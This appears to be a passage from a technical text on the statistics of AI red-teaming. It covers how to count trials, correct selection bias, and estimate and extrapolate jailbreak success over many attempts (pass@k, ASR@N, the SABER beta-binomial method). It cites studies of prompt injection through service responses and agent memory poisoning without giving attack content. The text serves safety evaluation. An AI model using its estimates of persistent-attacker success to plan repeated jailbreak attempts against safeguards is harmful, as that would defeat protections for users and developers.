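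Correlations in real evaluations can be much stronger. On DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, Miller's clustered standard errors were three times the naive ones, a design effect of about nine. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) analyses 15,960 recorded attacks on AI agents, from only 266 pairs of tasks. Of the 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% reached the agent through a service's response rather than a local file. The paper's interval for this share, which allows for clustering by task, is 80.1% to 89.4%. Treating the 9,199 successes as independent would give an interval less than a sixth as wide.

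Unequal clusters reduce the effective sample size further. If all trials within each cluster have the same outcome, the effective sample size is the square of the total number of trials divided by the sum of the squared cluster sizes. Two clusters of 90 and 10 trials then count as only 1.2 independent observations. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory, had nine unequal clusters in one arm of its experiment, equivalent to 5.36 observations by this formula. The plan required at least ten clusters with successes in each arm, but the whole design contained only 12 distinct configurations. The researchers call this a design defect and attribute it to sizing the experiment by individual trials.

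### What counts as one trial

The tester has to define one trial before anyone can calculate a standard error. Kaur distinguishes between prompts, whole campaigns and independent replications, and uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 to show how a result can become ambiguous when the numerator and denominator use different units.

Anthropic tested 328 held-out prompts, and for four of them the model gave at least one response that was scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% according to Kaur. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the per-response rate can't be calculated because the card doesn't report how many responses were harmful. Kaur considers that rate more relevant to deployment, since users receive responses.

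A reader can at best put limits on the single-attempt success rate. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count as a success, the four successful prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of between 0.24% and 1.22%. The per-prompt figure would then be an ASR@5 rather than a single-attempt rate.

Kaur recommends publishing the unit, the exact counts in that unit, the number of responses per prompt and either ρ or the effective sample size. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described the dependence between results.

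For an adaptive campaign, the unit is the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last response, has run one trial. The probes aren't independent and don't share a success probability, so no value of ρ makes them equivalent to a sample of ordinary attempts. A second trial requires a new campaign with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

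Suppose we run five such campaigns, each ending at its first success or after 100 probes, and two of them succeed. The estimated chance that a campaign succeeds is 40%, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Dividing two successes by roughly 500 probes would give 0.4% and a much smaller standard error, but that figure estimates neither a campaign's chance of success nor the average success probability of ordinary prompts.

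### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Red-teamers tend to save the attacks that work, and a test set built from those attacks gives a biased estimate of μ. Suppose a developer tries each candidate prompt once, keeps the ones that succeed and later tests them with fresh attempts. A prompt with success probability θ has a probability θ of entering the set, so the average success probability within the set is the mean of θ² divided by μ. In the running data, this is the 1.20% found earlier divided by 3.3%, or about 36%. With a larger set chosen the same way, the estimate would converge to that figure instead of μ, so the estimator is also inconsistent.

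The bias is even larger if the developer reuses the attempts that selected the prompts, because their success rate is 100% by construction. An unchanged model can then appear to improve, because the rate falls from 100% to about 36% when the developer tests the saved prompts again.

One test set in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) was selected this way. After models began to score too highly on an older set for it to measure progress, OpenAI built a new one around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set don't represent average production traffic. Such a set is useful for finding remaining weaknesses, but comparisons on it may favour a new model over the older ones whose failures helped to select the cases.

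Selecting the best of several attack methods has a similar effect. If 17 methods all had a true success rate of 3.3% and independent errors of 0.81 points, the highest of the 17 measured rates would average about 4.8%. Choosing the method on one half of the prompts and measuring its rate on the other half removes this bias but increases the standard error.

A developer can also avoid the bias in the prompt set without keeping every failed prompt. For example, the developer can keep all the successes and a random tenth of the failures, make fresh attempts on both, and give each success a weight of 1 and each retained failure a weight of 10. If the candidates came from the target population, the weighted sum of measured rates divided by the original number of candidates is an unbiased estimate of μ. Reweighting cannot recover μ if the developer saved only the successes and did not record how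 many candidates failed.

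## Risk over repeated attempts, within the number tested

An exactly unbiased estimate of ASR@N is possible if the test made at least N attempts on each prompt (N ≤ n). The estimator comes from research on code generation, where ASR@N is called pass@k and a success is a working program. In the running data, it gives 9.8% for ASR@5 and 15.0% for ASR@10, while the plug-in estimate gives 8.6% and 11.5%, respectively.

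### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

Suppose c of the n attempts on a prompt succeeded. The plug-in estimate for that prompt is 1 − (1 − c/n)^N, and the estimate of ASR@N is the average of these values over the prompts. Using a separate rate for each prompt avoids the pooling error, but the estimate is still biased downward, by Jensen's inequality, for every N above 1 unless θ is exactly 0 or 1.

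The size of the bias follows from the earlier approximation, half the second derivative times the variance of the measured rate. The second derivative of 1 − (1 − θ)^N is −N(N − 1)(1 − θ)^(N−2), and the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, so

Bias ≈ −N(N − 1)θ(1 − θ)^(N−1) / (2n).

For a prompt with θ = 10%, at least one of five attempts succeeds 41.0% of the time. The plug-in estimate from ten recorded attempts averages 34.9%, which is 6.1 percentage points too low. The formula predicts a shortfall of 6.6 points.

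When successes are rare, the true risk is close to Nθ, so dividing the bias by Nθ gives a relative error of about −(N − 1)/(2n). This does not depend on θ, so the estimate is too low by a similar proportion on every hard prompt. The error shrinks slowly as n grows. With N = 100 and n = 500 recorded attempts, the estimate for a very hard prompt is still about 9% below the true risk on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, likewise found that the gap did not fully close even when the number of samples was more than five times k.

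They add that a model can seem to do better only because it was sampled more. In a safety test, a developer who makes fewer attempts per prompt therefore gets a lower risk estimate. If every prompt had θ = 1%, the true ASR@10 would be 9.6%, but the plug-in estimate would average 6.3% with ten attempts per prompt and 9.2% with a hundred.

Chen and colleagues attribute the error to sampling with replacement. The plug-in value is the chance of getting at least one success in N draws with replacement from the n recorded attempts, so the same attempt can be drawn more than once. Ten draws from ten attempts include only 6.5 different attempts on average. A prompt with one success in ten therefore gets a plug-in ASR@10 of 65%, even though the ten recorded attempts did include a success.

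### Counting subsets of the recorded attempts

The remedy is to draw without replacement. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a. The n recorded attempts contain C(n, N) subsets of size N. A subset has no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, N) of those. The share of subsets with at least one success is

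1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N).

Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator for pass@k. For a prompt with two successes in ten attempts and N = 5, there are 252 subsets of five attempts, 56 of which contain only failures. The estimate is 196/252, or 77.8%, compared with a plug-in value of 67.2%.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the estimator is unbiased.

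1. Take any N of the attempts, chosen without looking at the results. They include a success with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N, so a score of 1 for "at least one success" and 0 otherwise is an unbiased estimate.
2. Every subset of size N gives such a score, and an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased, even when the subsets overlap.

Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The number of successes c has probability C(n, c)θ^c(1 − θ)^(n−c), and the share of all-failure subsets is C(n − c, N)/C(n, N). Multiplying that share by C(n, c) gives C(n − N, c), so the average share is (1 − θ)^N times the total probability of a binomial distribution with n − N attempts. That total is 1, so the average share is (1 − θ)^N.

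The binomial coefficients get very large in real tests; C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues therefore cancel the common factors and multiply the remaining terms one at a time. The all-failure share equals the product of 1 − N/i for i from n − c + 1 to n. With c = 2 successes in n = 10 attempts and N = 5, the share is (1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10), or 22.2%.

A single test gives the whole curve up to N = n. The table shows the results of the subset estimator, the plug-in estimate and the pooled formula on the running data.

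| N | Subset estimator | Plug-in for each prompt | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 8.6% | 15.4% |
| 8 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 23.5% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 11.5% | 28.5% |

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over repeated tests, but its estimate for one prompt can be far from the truth. A prompt with θ = 5% has a 22.6% chance of at least one success in five attempts. After ten recorded attempts, the subset estimator gives 0 about 60% of the time and at least 50% the rest of the time, which averages to the true 22.6%. The 170 prompts with no successes all get an estimate of zero, which is too low for any of them where an attack can succeed. The estimates for prompts with recorded successes are high enough to compensate on average.

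Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) applies the same estimator to AI agents for k up to 128. The best settings can change with N. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100. A curve measured at a single temperature can therefore underestimate the success rate of an attacker who chooses the temperature to suit the number of attempts.

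The subset argument also works for fresh-prompt risk, with prompts in place of attempts. For each way of choosing M of the K prompts without replacement, we multiply the measured failure rates of the chosen prompts. Subtracting the average of these products from 1 gives an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − μ)^M, as long as M is no larger than K. For 50 uses, the running data give about 83%, slightly more than the plug-in figure of 81.3%.

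### What a fixed number of attempts can estimate

The requirement that N not exceed n is a mathematical limit, so no other formula can remove it. Kolmogorov proved in 1950 that a function of the success probability p has an unbiased estimator based on n independent yes-or-no trials if and only if the function is a polynomial in p of degree at most n.

One direction of the proof shows that only polynomials in p of degree at most n can be estimated without bias. Any estimator assigns a number to each possible sequence of results. A sequence with c successes has probability p^c(1 − p)^(n−c), which is a polynomial of degree n. The estimator's average is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its assigned number, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n. If the estimator is unbiased, this polynomial must equal the target function for every p.

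For the other direction, we only need an unbiased estimate of each power p^j with j up to n, since a polynomial is a weighted sum of powers and the same weighted sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased. By the subset argument, the share of subsets of size j that contain only successes, C(c, j)/C(n, j), has expected value p^j.

Lengyel adds in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* that these are the only unbiased estimators based on the count of successes. If two such estimators had the same average for every p, their difference would average zero for every p. Dividing that average by (1 − p)^n turns it into a polynomial in the odds p/(1 − p), and a polynomial that is zero for all positive odds has only zero coefficients. The two estimators would therefore agree for every count.

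ASR@N for a prompt is a polynomial of degree exactly N in θ. Walder and Karkhanis conclude that it can be estimated without bias from n attempts if and only if n is at least N. To estimate the risk when N is larger than n, a tester has to make further assumptions about how θ varies, as the next section explains.

Several other useful quantities are not polynomials in θ of any degree, so they have no unbiased estimate however many attempts are made. The average number of attempts until the first success, 1/θ, grows without limit as θ approaches 0, but an estimator with finitely many possible values has a bounded average. The odds, θ/(1 − θ), likewise grow without limit as θ approaches 1. The share of prompts with θ above a threshold has no unbiased estimate either, because it depends on a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which no polynomial does.

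Analysts often compare rare rates using the logarithm of θ. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) points out that the plug-in estimate of this logarithm has infinite bias, because there is always some chance of no successes and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding one to both the successes and the attempts makes the estimate finite but leaves it biased. In the running data, this correction would give each of the 170 prompts with no successes a rate of 1/11, or 9.1%, which is nearly three times the average rate over all prompts.

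### The price of unbiasedness on one prompt

The subset estimator is noisiest when N equals n. The only subset is then the full set of attempts, so the estimate is 0% if all of them failed and 100% otherwise. For a prompt with θ = 1% and 100 recorded attempts, the true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63.4%. The plug-in estimate averages 47.1%, which is far too low. The subset estimator is unbiased, but it never gives a value near 63.4%. By the uniqueness result, no unbiased estimator based on the count can.

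On this one prompt, the biased estimate is more accurate than the subset estimator, with a root mean squared error of 41 percentage points compared with 48.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the subset estimator for any N up to n. An average over subsets has a variance equal to the average covariance between two subsets chosen at random. Two subsets that share r attempts contain 2N − r different attempts, so both consist entirely of failures with probability (1 − θ)^(2N−r). If they shared nothing, the probability would be (1 − θ)^(2N). The variance is therefore

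Σ w(r) × [(1 − θ)^(2N−r) − (1 − θ)^(2N)], summed over r from 1 to N,

where w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r attempts. When N = n they share everything, and the variance becomes (1 − θ)^N[1 − (1 − θ)^N], as for a single toss of a coin.

Raising the number of attempts on the same prompt to 200, with N still at 100, reduces the standard deviation from 48 points to 30. Walder and Karkhanis give a simpler approximation of the variance for large n, N²θ(1 − θ)^(2N−1)/n, but it is unreliable when N is close to n. For 100 attempts and N = 100, it gives 58% of the true variance.

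Noise of this kind can make training less effective. Walder and Karkhanis trained Google's Gemma 2 9B model on mathematics problems, making 16 attempts at each. When they trained it to maximise pass@8, averaging over many subsets of eight attempts, it solved 48.4% of held-out problems within 16 attempts. An earlier method that aimed at pass@16, using a single subset of 16, reached 44.8%. Walder and Karkhanis suggest that the earlier method did worse because variance is higher at k = n.

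Evaluators sometimes add this kind of noise unnecessarily. *SALT* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports pass@8 from eight attempts per problem and averages the results of five such runs. This average is unbiased, but applying the subset estimator to all 40 attempts together would reduce the variance by about 28% for a problem with θ = 10%, without requiring more attempts.

### Why averaging over prompts rescues the estimate

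Averaging over prompts reduces independent errors but not a shared bias, as in the earlier example with squared rates. Suppose K prompts each have θ = 1% and 100 attempts, and the tester wants to estimate ASR@100. The mean squared error is 0.232/K for the subset estimator and 0.139/K + 0.027 for the plug-in estimate, where 0.027 is the square of the plug-in estimate's bias. The subset estimator is therefore more accurate with at least four prompts. With 200 prompts, its root mean squared error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for the plug-in estimate, nearly all of which is due to bias.

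In a real test θ varies across prompts, so the choice of prompts adds to the variance. When N = n, each prompt contributes a 0 or a 1 whose average is ASR@N, so the total variance with K independent prompts is ASR@N × (1 − ASR@N)/K. For ASR@10 in the running data, the estimate is 15.0% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

For smaller N, the tester can calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the 200 per-prompt estimates by √200, as for the average rate. The estimated ASR@5 is 9.8%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Putting each prompt's measured rate into the variance formula instead would be a mistake. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this gives an estimated error of zero for any prompt whose attempts all failed, which is the case for 170 of the 200 prompts. It would also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

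In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue that pass@k often gives unstable and misleading rankings of models when trials are few. They would replace it with a Bayesian estimate of the underlying success probability, which combines the data with a prior distribution over the values considered plausible beforehand. Their objection is a strong one for small test sets and for any comparison on individual prompts. But a developer concerned about persistent attackers still needs to estimate the chance of success over N attempts, and at low success rates the prior can dominate that estimate. A prior that treats all values of θ as equally likely would give each of the 170 prompts without a success a 47.6% chance of at least one in the next ten attempts. These prompts alone would push the estimate of ASR@10 above 40%.

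### Correcting the plug-in estimate with the jackknife

The jackknife reduces bias without requiring a special formula for each quantity. The tester calculates the plug-in estimate from all n attempts, then recalculates it n times, leaving out a different attempt each time. The corrected estimate is n times the full estimate minus (n − 1) times the average of the recalculated estimates.

If the bias were exactly a/n for some constant a, the full estimate would contribute a bias of n × a/n = a, and the leave-one-out estimates would contribute (n − 1) × a/(n − 1) = a. The jackknife subtracts the second from the first, so they cancel. A further bias term proportional to 1/n² would leave a remainder of about that size. For a smooth function, the jackknife therefore reduces the bias from order 1/n to order 1/n².

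For θ = 10%, N = 5 and ten attempts, the jackknife correction cuts the bias from 6.1 points to 0.5. In the running data it gives 9.7% for ASR@5, close to the unbiased 9.8%, and 14.4% for ASR@10. But it can produce impossible values, such as an ASR@10 of 106% for a prompt with two successes in ten attempts.

Jiao and colleagues show that the method can fail much worse when the function is not smooth. For some functions bounded between −1 and 1, the ordinary jackknife's worst-case bias grows in proportion to n. For p ln(1/p), the worst-case bias stays at order 1/n, the same as without the correction. ASR@N is smooth, but its derivatives grow with N, so a correction that relies on the terms after 1/n being small becomes less reliable as N approaches n.

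Jiao and colleagues also describe higher-order versions that combine estimates from several sample sizes to cancel more powers of 1/n. The bias of the plug-in ASR@N contains only powers from 1/n to 1/n^(N−1), so a version with N sample sizes removes all of it. The result is unbiased and depends only on the number of successes. The subset estimator is the only estimator with both properties, so the two are identical. For N = 2, the ordinary jackknife is enough and gives the same 5.4% in the running data. For larger N, the exact formula is easier to calculate, so there is no reason to prefer the jackknife.

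### When testers stop at the first success

Red-teamers often move to the next prompt as soon as an attack works. They record T, the number of attempts it took, which equals t with probability θ(1 − θ)^(t−1). Stopping at the first success changes which quantities have unbiased estimators.

If testing stops at the first success, on attempt T, the observed success rate, 1/T, overestimates θ on average. Its mean is −θ ln θ/(1 − θ), which is 25.6% when θ = 10%. This happens because an early success ends the test before later failures can offset it. T, however, is an unbiased estimate of 1/θ. The test goes beyond t attempts with probability (1 − θ)^t, and summing these probabilities over t = 0, 1, 2, … gives 1/θ. An unbiased estimate of 1/θ is possible here because T has no upper limit.

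Lengyel proves that this design allows unbiased estimates of exactly those functions of p that are analytic at p = 1, meaning that a power series in 1 − p represents them near that point. The logarithm of p is one such function, and its unbiased estimate is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1)), or zero if the first attempt succeeds. This is the inverse binomial sampling estimate from the 2020 paper on log-likelihoods. The odds of failure, (1 − p)/p, are also analytic at p = 1, and T − 1 is an unbiased estimate of them. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), have no unbiased estimate under this design because they are infinite at p = 1.

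The success probability θ can also be estimated without bias from a single run, but the only unbiased estimate is 1 if T = 1 and 0 otherwise, which ignores everything after the first attempt. Haldane showed in 1945 that testers can do better by continuing until they reach a chosen number of successes, r. If this takes S attempts, (r − 1)/(S − 1) is an unbiased estimate of θ for any r above 1, and according to Lengyel its standard error is about θ√((1 − θ)/(r − 2)) for r of at least 3. The relative error therefore depends mainly on r. With 27 successes it is about 20%, whether θ is 10% or 0.1%, although reaching 27 successes at 0.1% would take 27,000 attempts on average.

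The stopping rule can also reverse the bias of the plug-in risk. For θ = 10%, the true chance of at least one success in two attempts is 19.0%. The plug-in estimate averages 18.1% from ten fixed attempts, but 36.7% if the tester stops at the first success and estimates the rate as 1/T, where T is the number of attempts made.

Real tests also need a limit on the number of attempts, since testing a prompt that never succeeds would otherwise go on forever. With a limit, the number of attempts made is no longer an unbiased estimate of 1/θ. For θ = 1% and a limit of ten, it averages 9.6, whereas without a limit it would average 100.

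Suppose the testers in the running example had stopped testing each prompt at its first success, with a limit of ten attempts. The mean of the per-prompt success rates, averaged over the possible orders of the recorded results, would be about 6.2%, nearly twice the 3.3% from the full test. Dividing all successes by all attempts would give about 1.6%, because the easiest prompts would contribute the fewest attempts. Counting only first attempts would remove the bias but make the estimate less precise. Stopping early would have saved only about 8% of the attempts, since most prompts would have reached the limit anyway.

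Stopping early harms estimates of ASR@N less. The share of prompts with a success by attempt N is still an unbiased estimate for every N up to the attempt limit. For ASR@5 in the running data, the standard error of this estimate would be 2.1 points, compared with 1.7 for the subset estimator with all ten attempts.

The share of campaigns that succeeded by attempt N also remains valid for attackers who learn from earlier failures, provided each campaign starts afresh. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume independent attempts with a fixed success probability for each prompt, and note that this excludes adaptive jailbreaks. The subset estimator needs the same assumption whenever N is less than n, because it treats the tenth attempt as interchangeable with the first. If the attacker improves, the estimator overstates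 the risk at small N because its subsets include later attempts.

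## Extrapolating to more attempts than were tested

A persistent attacker may make a thousand attempts at a prompt that the tester tried only ten times. Kolmogorov's theorem rules out an unbiased estimate of ASR@1000 from ten attempts per prompt, and adding more prompts does not make a biased estimate converge on the true value. Every extrapolation therefore depends on an assumption about how θ varies across prompts. In the running data, methods that give nearly the same ASR@10 give values from 15% to 55% for ASR@1000, and cruder methods give 100% or more.

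### Why more prompts do not help

Suppose a tester makes two attempts at each prompt. The probability that a randomly drawn prompt yields two successes is the mean of θ², and the probability that it yields exactly one is twice the difference between the mean of θ and the mean of θ². These two means, the first two moments of the distribution of θ, therefore determine every expected share in the table of counts. The test cannot distinguish populations that agree on both moments, however much they differ otherwise.

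| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities | half the prompts at 0, half at 20% | 80% of prompts at 5%, 20% at 30% |
| Mean of θ | 10% | 10% |
| Mean of θ² | 2% | 2% |
| Prompts with 0, 1 and 2 successes | 82%, 16%, 2% | 82%, 16%, 2% |
| ASR@100 | 50.0% | 99.5% |

Half the prompts in A never produce a successful attack, however many attempts are made, while every prompt in B eventually does. Even with two attempts on each of a million prompts, a tester could not tell which population the prompts came from. An estimator that converged on 50% with data from A would also converge on 50% with data from B, so no estimator is consistent for both.

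A third attempt per prompt would in principle distinguish these two populations, because all three attempts would succeed on 0.40% of prompts in A and 0.55% in B. But the tester would need several thousand prompts to detect such a small difference reliably. Other pairs of populations agree on the first three moments, so a third attempt would not distinguish them.

The argument works for any n. The probability that a random prompt shows c successes is the mean of C(n, c)θ^c(1 − θ)^(n−c), which is a polynomial of degree n in θ. The distribution of the counts therefore depends only on the first n moments of θ, whereas ASR@N depends on the first N. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, credit the result to Teicher (1963).

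Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, apply it to language models. They prove that for every k above n, two populations can have identical counts but different values of pass@k. In one example, with 64 attempts per problem, success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 produce exactly the same counts as a finite set of probabilities. As k grows, the share of unsolved problems falls as 1/(k + 1) with the even spread but eventually falls exponentially with the finite set. Milletarì and Kundu cite a related paper, Pahan Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation is an assumption* (2026), which studies confidence intervals for pass@k and the limits on what one can learn from data about pass@k beyond the tested number of attempts.

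Sometimes, however, a few attempts are enough. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of many coins, each tossed twice, with about a quarter landing heads both times and a quarter tails both times. Nearly all the coins must be fair, because any variation between them would produce more matching pairs. Two tosses per coin therefore determine the whole distribution, which gives the answer for any number of tosses. Red-team data are rarely this simple, since a few prompts succeed easily and many never succeed.

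Tian and colleagues also show that, with enough prompts, the distribution of θ can be recovered to within an error of order 1/n. They measure the error as the average distance θ would have to move, across prompts, to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. No method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n), which is 2.5 percentage points for ten attempts. That may be accurate enough for some purposes, but much smaller shifts in θ near zero can greatly change ASR@1000.

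Suppose that, of the 200 prompts in the running test, 50 had a success probability of 7%, three had 40%, three had 80% and the other 144 could never succeed. The expected result would be about 168 prompts with no success, 18 with one and six or seven with two, close to the observed 170, 18 and 6. ASR@1000 would be 28%. If the 144 prompts instead had a success probability of 0.1%, the average θ would rise by only 0.07 percentage points. The expected result would be about 167 prompts with no success and 20 with one, but ASR@1000 would rise to 74%.

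### How wide the range can be

Singh and Singh calculated how much uncertainty remains in practice. They used a public data set in which two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 mathematics or programming problems. They treated the measured success rates as the true ones and worked out the success counts that an unlimited supply of such problems would produce with 16 or 64 attempts each. They then found the lowest and highest pass@1000 consistent with those counts.

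| Problems and model | Measured pass@1000 | Possible range, 16 attempts | Possible range, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to over 99.9% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

At 16 attempts, the ranges for the share of problems left unsolved span factors from 1.5 to more than 2,600. Percentage points of success matter more for estimating attack risk, and CodeContests has the widest range when measured that way. It also resembles red-team data most closely, since 87 of its 140 problems were never solved in 10,000 attempts.

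With 64 attempts, each range narrows almost to a single value. But these ranges assume the counts are known exactly, and a real test with 200 prompts adds sampling error. The tester also can't judge the width of the range from the hard prompts alone. Singh and Singh built sets of 128 artificial problems that differed only in the success probabilities of the 119 easiest. With 16 attempts, the gap between the highest and lowest possible unsolved shares ranged from 0.9 to 26 times the lowest share across these sets.

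Their rough warning sign is a large share of prompts with θ between 1/N and 1/n. In the running example, that range is 0.1% to 10%, where attacks succeed too rarely to show up reliably in ten attempts but often succeed at least once in a thousand.

A tester can also set limits on ASR@N without assuming anything about the distribution of θ. The lower limit is ASR@10, since ASR@1000 can't be lower than that. The upper limit comes from Jensen's inequality. A prompt's chance of a thousand failures is the hundredth power of its chance of ten failures, so the average chance of a thousand failures is at least the hundredth power of the average chance of ten. In the running data, 85% of prompts failed all ten times. Allowing for sampling error in that 85%, the 95% interval for ASR@1000 runs from about 10% to practically 100%. Singh and Singh describe this method as deliberately coarse, since it uses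 only the number of prompts without a success.

### Extending the measured curve

The most common way to extrapolate is to estimate ASR@1, ASR@2 and so on up to ASR@n, plot them on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues examine a version in which the logarithm of the success rate is linear in the logarithm of the number of attempts, so the rate follows a power law.

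A least-squares line of this kind fits the data in the running example well up to ten attempts, but its predicted success rate passes 100% at 177 attempts and reaches 310% at 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues saw the same failure in real data, where the regression often predicted success rates above 100%, so they had to cap these predictions before calculating the errors.

They list four faults in the method:

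- The points on the curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent. For a prompt with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one number of attempts determines the estimates at all the others.
- The points have very different variances, but ordinary regression weights them equally. For a prompt with θ = 1% and 100 recorded attempts, the variance of the estimated ASR@100 is more than 2,300 times that of the single-attempt rate.
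- Some data sets do not follow a power law at all.
- Those that do may follow it only at large numbers of attempts, beyond the range of the test.

As an example of how the last fault can mislead, suppose the share of prompts still without a success after k attempts is 0.85/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term is larger up to about 20 attempts, so a tester who made ten would mostly see its rapid decline. Extending the decline between one and ten attempts would predict that 0.24% of prompts still have no success after a thousand. The true share would be 2.6%, nearly all of it from the second term.

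Feng and colleagues discuss a different power law, which Hughes and others proposed in 2024 for repeated jailbreaks. It sets −log(ASR@N) equal to aN^(−b), where a and b are fitted constants. The predicted rate can't exceed 100%, and for the running data it is 55% at a thousand attempts. At ten attempts, the rates predicted by the two power laws are within one percentage point of each other.

### Fitting a beta distribution

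A tester can also estimate the distribution of θ and calculate ASR@N from it, instead of extending the curve. An earlier method of this kind treated each prompt's measured success rate as its true θ, sorted the rates into bins and chose the beta distribution that best matched the number in each bin. Kazdan and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated prompts with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, using 100 attempts per prompt. The fitted distribution put too much weight near zero. On real data, the method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

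Fitting the beta-binomial model directly to the counts by maximum likelihood avoids the binning. A prompt with no successes in ten attempts is then evidence that θ is low, but its θ is not set to exactly zero. The method also works if some prompts had more attempts than others.

Once α and β are known, ASR@N has an exact formula. Suppose a prompt has failed i times in a row. Under the beta model, the chance that the next attempt also fails is (β + i)/(α + β + i), which rises with each failure because a prompt that keeps resisting is probably a hard one. Multiplying these chances for i from 0 to N − 1 gives the probability of N failures:

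1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

When i is large, each factor is close to 1 − α/i. The logarithm of the product therefore falls by about α times the sum of 1/i, and that sum grows like the logarithm of N. This is the scaling law that Feng and colleagues derive:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. At large N, each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies the share of unbroken prompts by 2^(−α), so the share falls faster when α is larger. One passage in the paper states the opposite, but the paper's formulas are consistent with this reading.

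For the running data, the simplest fit matches the mean of θ, 3.3%, and the unbiased estimate of the mean of θ², 1.20%. This gives α = 0.064 and β = 1.86, and the model predicts an ASR@1000 of 34%. But the same fit gives an ASR@10 of 12.4%, compared with the 15.0% measured in the test. It also predicts about ten prompts with exactly one success, and the test had 18.

Maximum likelihood gives α = 0.091 and β = 2.52. This fit predicts 14.8% for ASR@10, much closer to the observed rate, and 43% for ASR@1000. The observed table is only about 2.4 times as probable under these values as under the moment-based ones, so there is little reason to prefer either fit. The two reasonable fits differ by nine percentage points at 1,000 attempts, even though both are beta distributions.

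### SABER and its anchored estimate

Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, combines a maximum likelihood fit with the scaling law. Its simplest form substitutes the fitted α and β into the formula above. They call this the plug-in form, but it differs from the plug-in estimate discussed earlier, which uses each prompt's own measured rate.

Their preferred form starts from the measured ASR@n instead. Dividing the scaling law at N attempts by the same law at n attempts cancels the constant C, which leaves

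ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

This anchored estimate doesn't depend on β and is correct at n by construction, so a poor fit at n causes less error. With the moment-based α of 0.064, the running data give 1 − 0.85 × 0.01^0.064, or about 37%. The maximum likelihood α gives 44%.

| Method | ASR@10 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in for each prompt | 11.5% | 15% |
| Beta fitted to two moments | 12.4% | 34% |
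| The same beta, anchored | 15.0% | 37% |
| Beta fitted by maximum likelihood | 14.8% | 43% |
| The same beta, anchored | 15.0% | 44% |
| Power law for −log(ASR@N) | 14.6% | 55% |
| Pooled rate | 28.5% | nearly 100% |
| Power law for ASR@N | 15.3% | 310% |

The per-prompt plug-in estimate stays at 15% however many attempts the attacker makes, because it assigns a success probability of zero to all 170 prompts that had no success in the test. That estimate is too low, and the pooled estimate is too high. The methods whose estimates fall between these two mostly agree at ten attempts, so comparing them with the test results would not show which is right at a thousand.

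Feng and colleagues tested the anchored estimate on 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench set, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. When they predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, the mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the per-prompt plug-in. For one of the judges, with Jailbreak-R1 as the attack method and GPT-4.1-mini as the target, the anchored estimate predicted ASR@50 to within 0.25 points from ten attempts per request, while the plug-in estimate was 22.7 points too low.

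These good results come from conditions that favour the method. The true ASR@1000 was above 87% in ten of the 12 combinations, so the prediction had little room to be wrong. The beta model's predicted ASR@N also approaches 100% as N grows, and these attacks ended up roughly there. The lowest true rate was 72%, and the comparison included nothing like a well-defended model on which 85% of prompts resist the first ten attempts. The main test also extrapolated by a factor of ten, whereas going from ten attempts to a thousand is a factor of 100.

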